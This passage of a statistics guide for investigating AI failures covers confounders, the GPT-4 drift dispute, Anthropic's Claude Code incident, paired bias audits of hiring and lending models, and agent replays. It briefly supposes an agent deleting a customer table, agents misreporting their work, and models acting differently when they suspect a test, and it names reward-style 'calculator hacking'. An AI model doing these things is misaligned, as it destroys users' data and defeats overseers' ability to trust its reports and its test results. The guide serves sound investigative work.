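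This table looks much like the one for agents A and B, where the overall rates were misleading, but the order of events is different. Programmers chose the hard tasks before agent A started work, while users wrote the long prompts after agent C had failed. An investigator needs to know this order, because it's impossible to work out which rates to trust from the arithmetic alone. A good rule is to control only for things that were settled before the system acted, so the length of the first prompt is safer to control for than the length of the last one.

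Even the length of the first prompt isn't always safe to control for, because users who have learned from experience that an agent needs detailed instructions will write longer prompts from the start. Prompt length can also reflect a harder task, so it can be both a confounder and a consequence of the agent's behavior. The investigator could measure difficulty another way, such as by the size of the codebase before the agent changed it. If there is no clean measure, the best option is to publish the results with and without the doubtful control and explain why they differ.

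### Common confounders for AI systems

Most comparisons of AI systems share a few confounders that have little to do with race, sex or credit.

| Confounder | How it can mislead | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses which model | Experts may choose one product and notice faults that beginners miss | Compare the same people's use of both models |
| Task difficulty | Users may save the hardest work for the model they trust most | Classify tasks by what was known before the model started |
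| Version changes | The model's name can stay the same while its settings or surrounding software change | Record the version of every component and the date |
| System prompts | A business customer's standing instructions may cause a fault that users blame on the model | Rerun the request with another customer's instructions |
| Memory | An assistant may repeat a mistake because it stored one from an earlier conversation | Rerun the request with the memory empty |
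| Attention after a viral story | Users look harder for the fault, and some try to provoke it | Separate ordinary requests from copies of the viral one |

Viral attention can distort a company's logs as well as the number of complaints. Suppose 10,000 ordinary conversations include ten cases of a behavior. After a screenshot goes viral, 200 curious users copy the prompt, and 100 of them get the same behavior. The logs now show 110 cases in 10,200 conversations, about eleven times the earlier rate, although the model responds to ordinary requests as it did before. The 100 new cases are evidence that the prompt triggers the behavior, but they belong in a separate count.

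### When users say a model has got worse

Complaints that a model has deteriorated involve most of these confounders at once. The model or the software around it may have changed. Users may also have moved on to harder work or become less impressed by what the model can do.

In the summer of 2023, many users said that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, denied it and suggested that people were noticing more faults because they used the model more. Days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to prove the users right. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

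The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". On a test of only non-prime numbers, the same habits would have given the June version a nearly perfect score. Another measure, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly, fell from 52% to 10% largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those answers as failures.

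The researchers later added numbers that weren't prime to the test, and accuracy fell from 84% for the older version to 51% for the newer one. So the model's behavior had changed, and some users had good reason to be annoyed. A program that relied on the old format, for example, might have stopped working. But the original figures were poor evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable in general.

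Anthropic's experience was almost the reverse, because users were right about faults that its tests had missed. In September 2025, the company traced a wave of complaints about Claude to three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. Users were right again the next spring about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On April 14, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported growing anger over Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three separate changes.

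| In effect (2026) | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| April 16 to April 20 | A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | Lower coding quality |

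InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that users described very different problems depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Someone who never left a session idle, for example, would have missed the second fault. This inconsistency made the complaints resemble normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic says it had trouble at first telling the two apart.

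An average could easily hide a fault like this. Suppose 5% of sessions sit idle for an hour and the bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 4% to 12%. The overall rate rises only from 4% to 4.4%, although the affected users see three times as many failures. A benchmark that runs every task in a fresh session would show no change.

Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

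The other two changes were medium effort and the message limits. Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent, but the company had underestimated how much users would mind. Several weeks of testing the message limits had shown no decline. Anthropic found one only when it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the instructions to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model, and the company withdrew the limits.

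The timing of complaints would have been a poor guide to these causes. Nolan's article appeared four days after Anthropic fixed the second problem and two days before it introduced the third. Only users still running an older version could have had any of the three faults that day. An analyst who compared complaints before and after April 14 could have concluded that nothing was wrong, or blamed the wrong change.

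Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, were unaffected, which gave the company a useful comparison. If failures rise in Claude Code but stay flat on similar tasks through the API, the software around the model is a more likely cause than the model. Willison concluded that the complaints were based on real problems but that the models were not to blame. Claude Code had still become worse for customers, even though those who blamed the model were wrong about the cause.

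The company whose product failed wrote this account, although it admits embarrassing mistakes and credits users' specific, reproducible examples with helping to find them. The account gives good evidence that the three changes caused real problems. It doesn't give the number of affected sessions or the share of complaints each change explains, so some of the anger may have had other causes.

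## Testing with matched pairs

A paired test avoids the problem of missing information, such as the credit scores CNN lacked. The investigator submits two cases that differ in only one feature and compares the results. If two loan applications list the same credit score, income and debts, none of these can explain why a lender approves only one. The same goes for anything else the applications share, including details the investigator never thought of as confounders.

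Suppose an auditor wants to know whether résumé-screening software treats Black and white applicants differently. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the one feature to vary. A résumé doesn't usually state the applicant's race, so the auditor changes the name, which is only a signal of it.
2. Write the matched cases. They should be plausible for the job and neither hopeless nor outstanding, since the software would treat both versions of such a résumé alike.
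3. Randomize. A human employer would notice two identical résumés, so the auditor writes two similar ones and lets chance decide which gets which name. If the software compares résumés side by side, chance should also decide which comes first.
4. Fix the outcome in advance, such as an invitation to interview. An auditor who records 20 unrelated outcomes will find, on average, one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level even if there is no discrimination.
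5. Analyze the results by pair, counting the pairs in which only one version succeeded.

### Résumés with different names

For the best-known test of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Most ads received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each kind, chosen at random, got a distinctively Black name. They took the names from birth records and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many people didn't associate with a particular race.

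Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so applicants with white names needed about ten applications to get one callback and those with Black names needed about 15. Employers treated both groups equally for 88% of the ads, mostly because they called nobody. They favored white names for 8.4% of the ads and Black names for 3.5%. One employer who calls only Emily may have picked between similar résumés at random, but random picks would not favor white names more than twice as often as Black names.

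In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters reported a much larger experiment, with 83,643 applications to 108 companies. They tried to sample 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and normally sent four pairs of applications to each job. They registered their analysis plan and counted any attempt to contact the applicant within 30 days. Companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

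Kline and colleagues tested each company many times, so they could also see which companies the gap came from. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce at most about one false positive among the 23. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women.

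### Testers at lenders

Lending tests often use people instead of paper. In 2023 the Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to 50 bank branches in Virginia and New York for a study called *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets*. The testers posed as small business owners who wanted credit. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment* (2024), lenders showed interest in an application from 40% of the white testers but 23% of the Black testers. CFPB reports that the white testers' credit profiles were similar to or weaker than the Black testers', so creditworthiness is unlikely to explain the gap. The branches were in just two counties, so these percentages are not national rates.

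People are also harder to match than résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that testers usually know what a study is about and may unconsciously act in ways that produce the expected result. Tests with people cost more, so they tend to be small, and one badly matched pair can strongly affect the outcome.

A visit to a lender can be measured in many ways, such as by how long the meeting lasted or which loans the officer mentioned. HUD (2002), the federal housing department, reported that in tests of mortgage lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago, most people who asked about a loan received equal treatment. Turner, Godfrey and Ross found in *Other Things Being Equal* that Black and Hispanic testers in Los Angeles fared worse on some measures, but the overall pattern did not differ statistically from equal treatment. Someone who chose the measure after the visits could have used them to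 argue for either unequal or equal treatment.

### How identical résumés can still mislead

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even perfectly matched applications can create a false gap or hide a real one. Neumark explains why in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. A résumé shows only part of what an employer cares about, so the employer has to guess at the rest, such as reliability. Employers may think two groups are equally reliable on average but that reliability varies more in one of them.

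Suppose an employer interviews every applicant whose total quality, seen and unseen, seems to reach a fixed threshold. Unseen quality averages zero for both white and Black applicants, but its standard deviation is 1.5 points for white applicants and 1 point for Black applicants.

| Résumés used in the test | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One point below the bar | 25% | 16% |
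| One point above the bar | 75% | 84% |

With the weaker résumés, applicants pass only if their unseen quality is unusually high, which is true of more white applicants. With the stronger résumés, applicants fail only if their unseen quality is unusually low, which is also true of more white applicants. The employer therefore seems to discriminate against Black applicants in the first test and in favor of them in the second, although it applies the same bar to everyone.

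Neumark proposes a correction that uses résumés of different quality. In his model, the chances of a callback are

white applicants: Φ((βx − c)/σ_W)

Black applicants: Φ((βx + γ − c)/σ_B)

Here x is the quality shown on the résumé, β is the weight employers give it, c is the bar for a callback, and σ_W and σ_B are the standard deviations of unseen quality among white and Black applicants. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The term γ is discrimination, which is negative if employers mark Black applicants down. If every résumé has the same x, we can't tell whether a low callback rate for Black applicants comes from γ or from σ_B. If x varies, its measured effect is β/σ_W for white applicants and β/σ_B for Black applicants. Dividing the first by the second gives σ_B/σ_W, which lets us estimate γ.

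Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suit this method because the study used both stronger and weaker résumés. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. In his main analyses, Neumark estimated that unseen quality varied 15% to 37% more among Black applicants and that discrimination lowered their callback rate by about 5 to 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points before the correction. The corrected estimates are much less precise, though, and the difference in variation could be due to chance.

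The correction also assumes that employers give credentials the same weight for both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that employers may pay less attention to what is on a résumé with a Black name, which would make that assumption false.

Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten studies. The evidence of discrimination in housing held up. In the labor market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the correction makes estimates less precise, but the results are a good reason to vary the quality of résumés in any new test. This is easy when testing software, and an auditor can even use résumés from across the whole range that the software receives in practice.

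### What a name conveys besides race

A name can also suggest social class, so an employer who avoids Lakisha may be reacting to her presumed upbringing. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each first name with the education of mothers who had chosen that name and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no clear differences in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex.

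These checks make it less likely that class explains the gap, but they can't rule out that employers associate all distinctively Black names with poverty. Even if they do, applicants with those names would lose interviews. Kline and colleagues expect that courts would treat such assumptions about a group as a pretext for discrimination. To explain the gap and not just measure it, an auditor should use many names with different class associations. Adding a Black student society to the résumé would make race clearer, but it could also suggest leadership or political views.

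### Paired audits of language models

An auditor can submit the same résumé to a language model under two names, thousands of times. An audit usually needs repeated runs of the same pair to show how much the answer varies at random, and many different résumés to show whether the result applies beyond one applicant.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. Each model read a profile and a few facts about a real job posting, then answered "yes" or "no" to giving the candidate a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.1 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names, about the same gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

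This is strong evidence that the newer models did not favor white names in this test. It is weaker evidence of a change between generations of models, because only one model was from 2023. The prompts were also much simpler than the instructions a real employer might use.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that adding realistic details to a prompt can substantially increase measured bias. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated bias, and Karvonen and Marks got the same result with short prompts. They then added the name and location of a real company and a description of its culture. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates, even though the prompt still told the model not to discriminate.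 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Asking models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Newer models may respond differently, but an auditor should still test with the employer's actual instructions, because a model that shows no gap with a short prompt may show one in the finished product.

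The two versions in a pair can also differ in more ways than they seem to. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The estimates for the male versions were 1% to 3% higher on average, but those versions also included words such as "decisive" where the female versions had words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés identical descriptions, the name, title and pronouns still raised the male estimate in some cases. In those cases, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

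In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once with its real neighborhood data and once with data from a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. Three models denied the minority-neighborhood versions significantly more often. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B denied 55% of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, but 34% of the same applications with data from mostly white neighborhoods.

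The applications in each pair differed in two fields, the neighborhood's share of minority residents and its income relative to the area. Agarwal and colleagues matched the incomes closely, so income probably doesn't explain the 21-point gap, but identical incomes would have ruled it out. Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, so the denial rates don't apply to ordinary borrowers.

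The results also depended on which outcome was measured. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, approved the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it denied both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version. A real applicant might think there were more problems to fix before reapplying.

Llama-3.1-8B also had the largest gap in favor of Black names in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. A model can therefore favor a group in one task and disadvantage it in another, so auditors should report the task and the signal of race they used along with the gap.

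### Replaying an agent's task

Investigators can also use matched pairs when an AI agent misbehaves. They replay the reported task with two models, or two versions of one model, and keep everything else the same. If a coding agent deleted a customer table, the investigator restores a copy of the files and database from just before the request in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can't affect real systems. Both models get the same instructions, tools and permissions, and the investigator resets the sandbox after every run. The investigator should check the database to see what happened, rather than rely on the agent's report.

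The investigator also has to choose where the replay starts. If it starts at the beginning of the session, a newer version may never open the live database, which is useful to know. Starting just before the deletion shows what the newer version would do if it got that far, but that version then has to continue from another model's decisions, which it might not have made itself.

The replay compares the models if the surrounding software stays the same, and the products if each model runs in the software it normally comes with. A customer choosing between coding agents needs the product comparison, while a developer looking for the cause of a fault may need both.

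Even a careful replay leaves out parts of the original situation. The user's company may have had other connected systems, unusual settings or a much larger database. Privacy rules may also require the investigator to replace real customer records with invented ones. That could change the result, because an agent that sees a table of made-up names has more reason to treat it as test data.

A long history is also hard to restore. The agent may have acted after hours of work, with notes from earlier sessions in its memory. Replaying only the last request will leave out an instruction from the first hour, such as "stop asking me to confirm everything".

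A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. It might be more careful than usual, or it might delete a table freely because it thinks nothing is real. In a comparison between versions, a newer one that recognizes sandboxes better and is more careful in them will look safer than it is. The investigator can make the sandbox more realistic and see whether the results change. They can also compare the replay with logs of similar real tasks, because a simulation can miss most of a behavior, as OpenAI's did with calculator hacking.

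### Why only the pairs that differ count

Suppose an investigator replays 1,000 different cleanup requests with versions A and B of an agent. In 60 pairs, only A avoids an unrequested deletion, and in 30 pairs, only B does. The other 910 pairs are ties.

| | B avoids deletion | B deletes |
|---|---|---|
| **A avoids deletion** | 880 | 60 |
| **A deletes** | 30 | 30 |

A makes 60 unrequested deletions in total and B makes 90, a difference of 30. The ties do not affect this difference, because each one adds the same amount to both totals. If both versions had made deletions in 430 pairs instead of 30, the totals would be 460 and 490, and the difference would still be 30. Only the 90 discordant pairs, in which the results differ, show which version did better.

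If the versions were equally safe, each discordant pair would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. The expected number favoring A would be 45, with a standard deviation of √(90 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.7. The actual number, 60, is about 3.2 standard deviations higher. McNemar's test does the same calculation in squared form:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900/90 = 10

The square root of 10 is about 3.2. Chance would produce an imbalance this large, in either direction, only about twice in a thousand such tests. (Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3 here.)

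Treating the runs as two unrelated samples of 1,000 wastes the information in the pairs. Totals of 60 and 90 would then be about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and totals of 460 and 490 would be only 1.3 apart, which could easily be chance. McNemar's test gives 3.2 in both cases because it removes the variation between easy and hard requests.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the investigator had replayed ten requests 100 times each, one odd request could account for all 60 pairs that favor A. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, so they also analyzed the data with each posting as a single unit, and their main conclusions held.

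Ties do affect the size of the difference. Version A's failure rate is 3 percentage points lower if the 90 discordant pairs are among 1,000 pairs, but only 0.03 points lower if they are among 100,000. McNemar's test gives the same result in both cases.

Counting discordant pairs can also expose a problem that doesn't show up in the average. In the hiring audit, changing the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 favored the Black name and 1,460 the white name. These largely canceled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) warns that ordinary fairness audits may miss this kind of instability. To find out whether race is responsible, an auditor can swap two names from the same group. If the answer changes just as often, the model is sensitive to names in general, and some applicants are losing interviews for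 no good reason.

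## How much data is enough and how large a difference matters

### When the tests find no failures

Suppose a developer fixes the email assistant, then tests it on 1,000 varied email requests and finds no false reports. The true failure rate could still be one in 500. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 clean tests is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%, which is too high to dismiss.

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of what clean tests can exclude. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. At that rate, a completely clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests the limit is three in 1,000, or one in 333. The developer would need 1,500 clean tests to exclude a rate of one in 500, and 60,000 to exclude one in 20,000.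 (The Wilson interval gives slightly higher limits because it is a two-sided range.)

*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter in the newest reference manual for US judges, gives an example from forensic science. Firearms examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and never wrongly matched a pair, but their long-run rate of false matches could still be as high as 6.5%, or about one in 15.

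A single failure in 1,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from three in 1,000 to about 4.7 in 1,000. As with reruns of a reported case, both limits apply only to the conditions tested.

### Telling one rate from another

It takes far more data to compare two small rates. Suppose users complain that the new version makes false reports twice as often as the old one, and the developer wants to know whether the rate has risen from one in 1,000 sessions to two. The number of sessions it needs depends partly on the power of the test, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of sessions in each group is

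n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves an estimate. An observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to pass the 5% test. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the observed difference below the threshold half the time. A true difference 0.84 standard errors larger would pass 80% of the time. With true rates of p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, an 80% chance of passing requires about 23,500 sessions of each version.

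| Rates to tell apart | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1.1 in 1,000 | 1,650,000 |

In each of the first three rows, the developer would expect about 23 failures in one group and 47 in the other. The number of failures matters more than the number of sessions, so rare behaviors need large samples.

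With only 5,000 sessions of each version, the power would be about 25%, so the developer would miss a real doubling three times out of four. Kaye and Stern describe a nonsignificant result from a test with such low power as inconclusive rather than negative. A significant result would also be misleading about the size of the increase. At 5,000 sessions, only an observed difference of about 1.5 in 1,000 or more is statistically significant, which overstates the true increase of one in 1,000 by at least half.

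In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that research on evaluating language models had largely ignored other sciences' methods for planning experiments, and offered formulas for comparing two models.

### Many sessions from one user

The 23,500 figure assumes that the sessions are independent. But a user with an unusual mail setup may get the same false report every day, so ten sessions from that user contain less information than one session each from ten users. The design effect measures how much this clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

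design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the within-user correlation. The correlation is 0 if sessions from the same user are no more alike than sessions from different users, and 1 if all of a user's sessions have the same outcome.

Suppose the developer collects 23,500 sessions of each version from 2,350 users, ten sessions per user, and the within-user correlation ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 23,500 sessions provide only as much information as about 12,400 independent ones. To get back to 80% power, the developer needs about 44,700 sessions of each version from 4,470 users. Recording more sessions from the original 2,350 users would help much less, because with this correlation they can never provide more information than 2,350/0.1 = 23,500 independent sessions.

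The formula also assumes that every user contributes the same number of sessions. If one user supplies 500 of 1,000 sessions and 500 other users supply one each, the average is about two sessions per user, which gives a design effect of only 1.1. But m should be the average weighted by sessions, which is about 250, and the design effect is then about 26. Those 1,000 sessions carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. Transluce's study has this problem, because a single developer accounted for almost half of its severe evasion cases.

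An investigator who doesn't know ρ can estimate the uncertainty by resampling, which means drawing many artificial samples from the real data and seeing how much the result varies among them. The investigator should draw users, each with all of their sessions, rather than single sessions.

Testing the same request repeatedly reveals little about the other ways a user might ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

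Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analyzed the results with mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. This method required more assumptions about the data than simple averages did, but it estimated generalized accuracy more precisely and showed where the variation came from. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the AI models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical arguments. Their answers to any one question were more consistent in the table set than in the logic set, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. An investigator who finds the pattern seen in the table set should add new requests, since repeating the old ones would mostly produce the same answers.

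### Two or three standard deviations

Courts often ask whether a disparity exceeds "two or three standard deviations". The phrase comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), in which the Supreme Court considered how a Texas county chose its grand jurors. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population, so random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans among the 870 people summoned over 11 years. The actual number was 339. The standard deviation was √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court said that for such large samples, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

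Kaye and Stern explain that two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 5%, and three to about 0.3%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. These thresholds are quite different, and it's unclear which one the phrase requires. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in 2014, "Every number greater than two or three is greater than two." Most federal courts have settled on the 5% level in disparate impact cases.

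Judges often misread the 5% significance level as a 5% probability that chance explains the result. Suppose investigators check 100 viral claims that an update made an assistant worse, and only ten are true. With 80% power, they will on average confirm eight of the ten. At the 5% level, they will also wrongly confirm about 4.5 of the 90 false claims, so more than a third of their "significant" findings will be wrong.

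The two-or-three rule works poorly for small samples because it relies on the normal curve. If one agent deletes data in five of ten replays and another in none of ten, the usual formula gives a difference of 2.6 standard deviations and a p-value of about 1%. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements directly, gives about 3%. The difference is still significant at the 5% level, so 20 replays can be enough when the gap is large.

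Lawyers sometimes argue that a sample is too small for any meaningful analysis, and courts have compared sample sizes with those in earlier cases. Kaye and Stern reject a fixed minimum. They are more concerned that a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference, and that its assumptions are hard to check.

### When a difference is real but small

With enough data, almost any difference will be statistically significant. Suppose an assistant fails in 1.00% of a million sessions before an update and 1.03% of a million afterward. The standard error of the difference is about 0.014 percentage points, so the gap of 0.03 points is about 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large, but it amounts to only about one extra failure per 3,300 sessions.

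Statisticians call a difference practically significant if it is large enough to matter. No formula can determine that, because an extra 300 failures per million sessions would be trivial if they were spelling mistakes but alarming if they were deleted databases. The developer should choose the smallest difference that matters before seeing the data, then compare it with the confidence interval. Here, the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 580 extra failures per million sessions. If the developer cares only about increases of 1,000 or more, the data are good evidence that the update is acceptable. If it cares about increases of 400 or more, the result is inconclusive even though it is statistically significant.

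Courts disagree about whether discrimination plaintiffs must prove practical significance. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found a statistically significant disparity too small to establish disparate impact. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), the p-value was one in 50,000, but the Tenth Circuit upheld a ruling against older workers because the company had hired only about 50 fewer of them than expected, out of nearly 7,300.

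The First Circuit took the opposite view in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department tested its officers' hair for cocaine every year, and those who tested positive lost their jobs unless they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,835 on white officers and cadets (0.3%). The plaintiffs denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives for a type of hair common among Black people.

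The rate of positive tests was about one percentage point higher among Black officers and cadets than among white ones, but it was also almost five times as high. Kayatta, the judge who wrote the opinion, found both descriptions unhelpful and instead measured the gap in standard deviations, which came to 7.14. But that figure measures only how poorly chance explains the gap, so an investigator should still report the gap itself, and a count of people can make its size clearer. At the white rate, Black officers and cadets would have had about 12 positive tests, 43 fewer than they did.

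Kayatta saw some merit in requiring practical significance, because very small disparities are unlikely to come from hidden intentional discrimination and it is hard to know whether another practice would reduce them. But he knew of no accepted measure that would let judges and juries apply the requirement predictably, and he thought the later steps of a disparate impact case already protected employers. The court held that the Boston plaintiffs had made their initial case and sent the dispute back to decide whether the department could justify the test. *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) argues for the requirement.

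Kayatta's objection is strongest for courts, which have to apply one standard to many employers. A developer can set a different threshold for each kind of failure and publish its reasons.

### The four-fifths rule

The Boston police had proposed the four-fifths rule as a measure of practical significance. It comes from 1978 federal guidelines on how employers select workers. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact. An employer that hires 20% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants fails the test, because 14/20 is 70%.

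The result can depend on whether one counts successes or failures. In the Boston case, about 98.7% of Black officers and cadets passed the drug test, compared with 99.7% of white ones, so the Black pass rate was 99% of the white pass rate. The trial judge used these pass rates, according to Califano and Kappelman (2012), and ruled for the department. The white failure rate, however, was only 21% of the Black failure rate.

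In a starker example that Kayatta invented, a police department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers fires 90 Black officers and no white ones. It keeps 82% of its Black officers and 100% of its white officers, so it satisfies the rule. If the rule applied to firing rates instead, firing a single Black officer and no white ones would violate it.

The rule also doesn't account for sample size. If an employer hires four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's hiring rate is 75% of the men's, but hiring one more woman would have closed the gap. The guidelines therefore say that larger differences may not count when they are based on small numbers and aren't statistically significant.

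The rule is almost useless for rare AI failures when applied to success rates. An assistant that works in 99.9% of one group's sessions and 99.0% of another's easily satisfies it, although the second group has ten times as many failures per session. The rule makes more sense for software that selects a fairly large share of applicants, but even there it is only a first check.

The rule may soon lose its official status at the EEOC. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC then projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretation of the guidelines, effective January 2027. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate impact liability will outlast the guidelines.

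### Testing a suspicion on fresh data

A viral case is a good source of hypotheses, but the data that suggested a hypothesis can't also provide a fair test of it.

Suppose 200 companies use the email assistant, each makes 1,000 requests a week, and the true failure rate is 0.5% for all of them. The average company will see five failures a week, but the probability that at least one company will see 12 or more in a given week by chance is about two in three. An employee at that company is especially likely to post an angry complaint. An investigator who then checks the company's logs for that week will find more than twice the average failure rate, about three standard deviations above expectation. But nothing is wrong with the company's setup, and it should expect five failures the next week, like every other company.

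The investigator should write down the hypothesis, the case definition and the planned comparison, then test the hypothesis on data nobody has searched. Data from later weeks may be unsuitable because people who saw the post may try to reproduce the failure. Logs from the month before the incident are often better, as long as the system hasn't changed. If the only data are from the week of the complaint, the investigator can still report the excess, but should explain how the company came to their attention.

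### Many subgroups and repeated looks

Testing many groups creates the same problem without any viral post. If an investigator tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each result then has to reach the 0.25% level, or about three standard deviations. At that stricter level, the investigator would need about 44,700 sessions in each group, instead of 23,500, to detect a doubling from one to two failures in 1,000.

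The correction can be too strict when groups overlap. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), an expert compared layoffs in five overlapping groups of older workers and found a significant disparity in three. The Third Circuit held that the evidence could be admissible without a particular conservative correction. Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant findings that are false. This suits an investigator who wants leads to check further.

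Kaye and Stern warn that no correction can fully account for an analyst who tried many statistical models and kept the most satisfying one. They want researchers to disclose every comparison they made. For an AI audit, that includes the groups, definitions and time periods that produced nothing interesting.

Testing the same comparison repeatedly as data comes in also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a developer runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the risk rises from 5% to about 19%.

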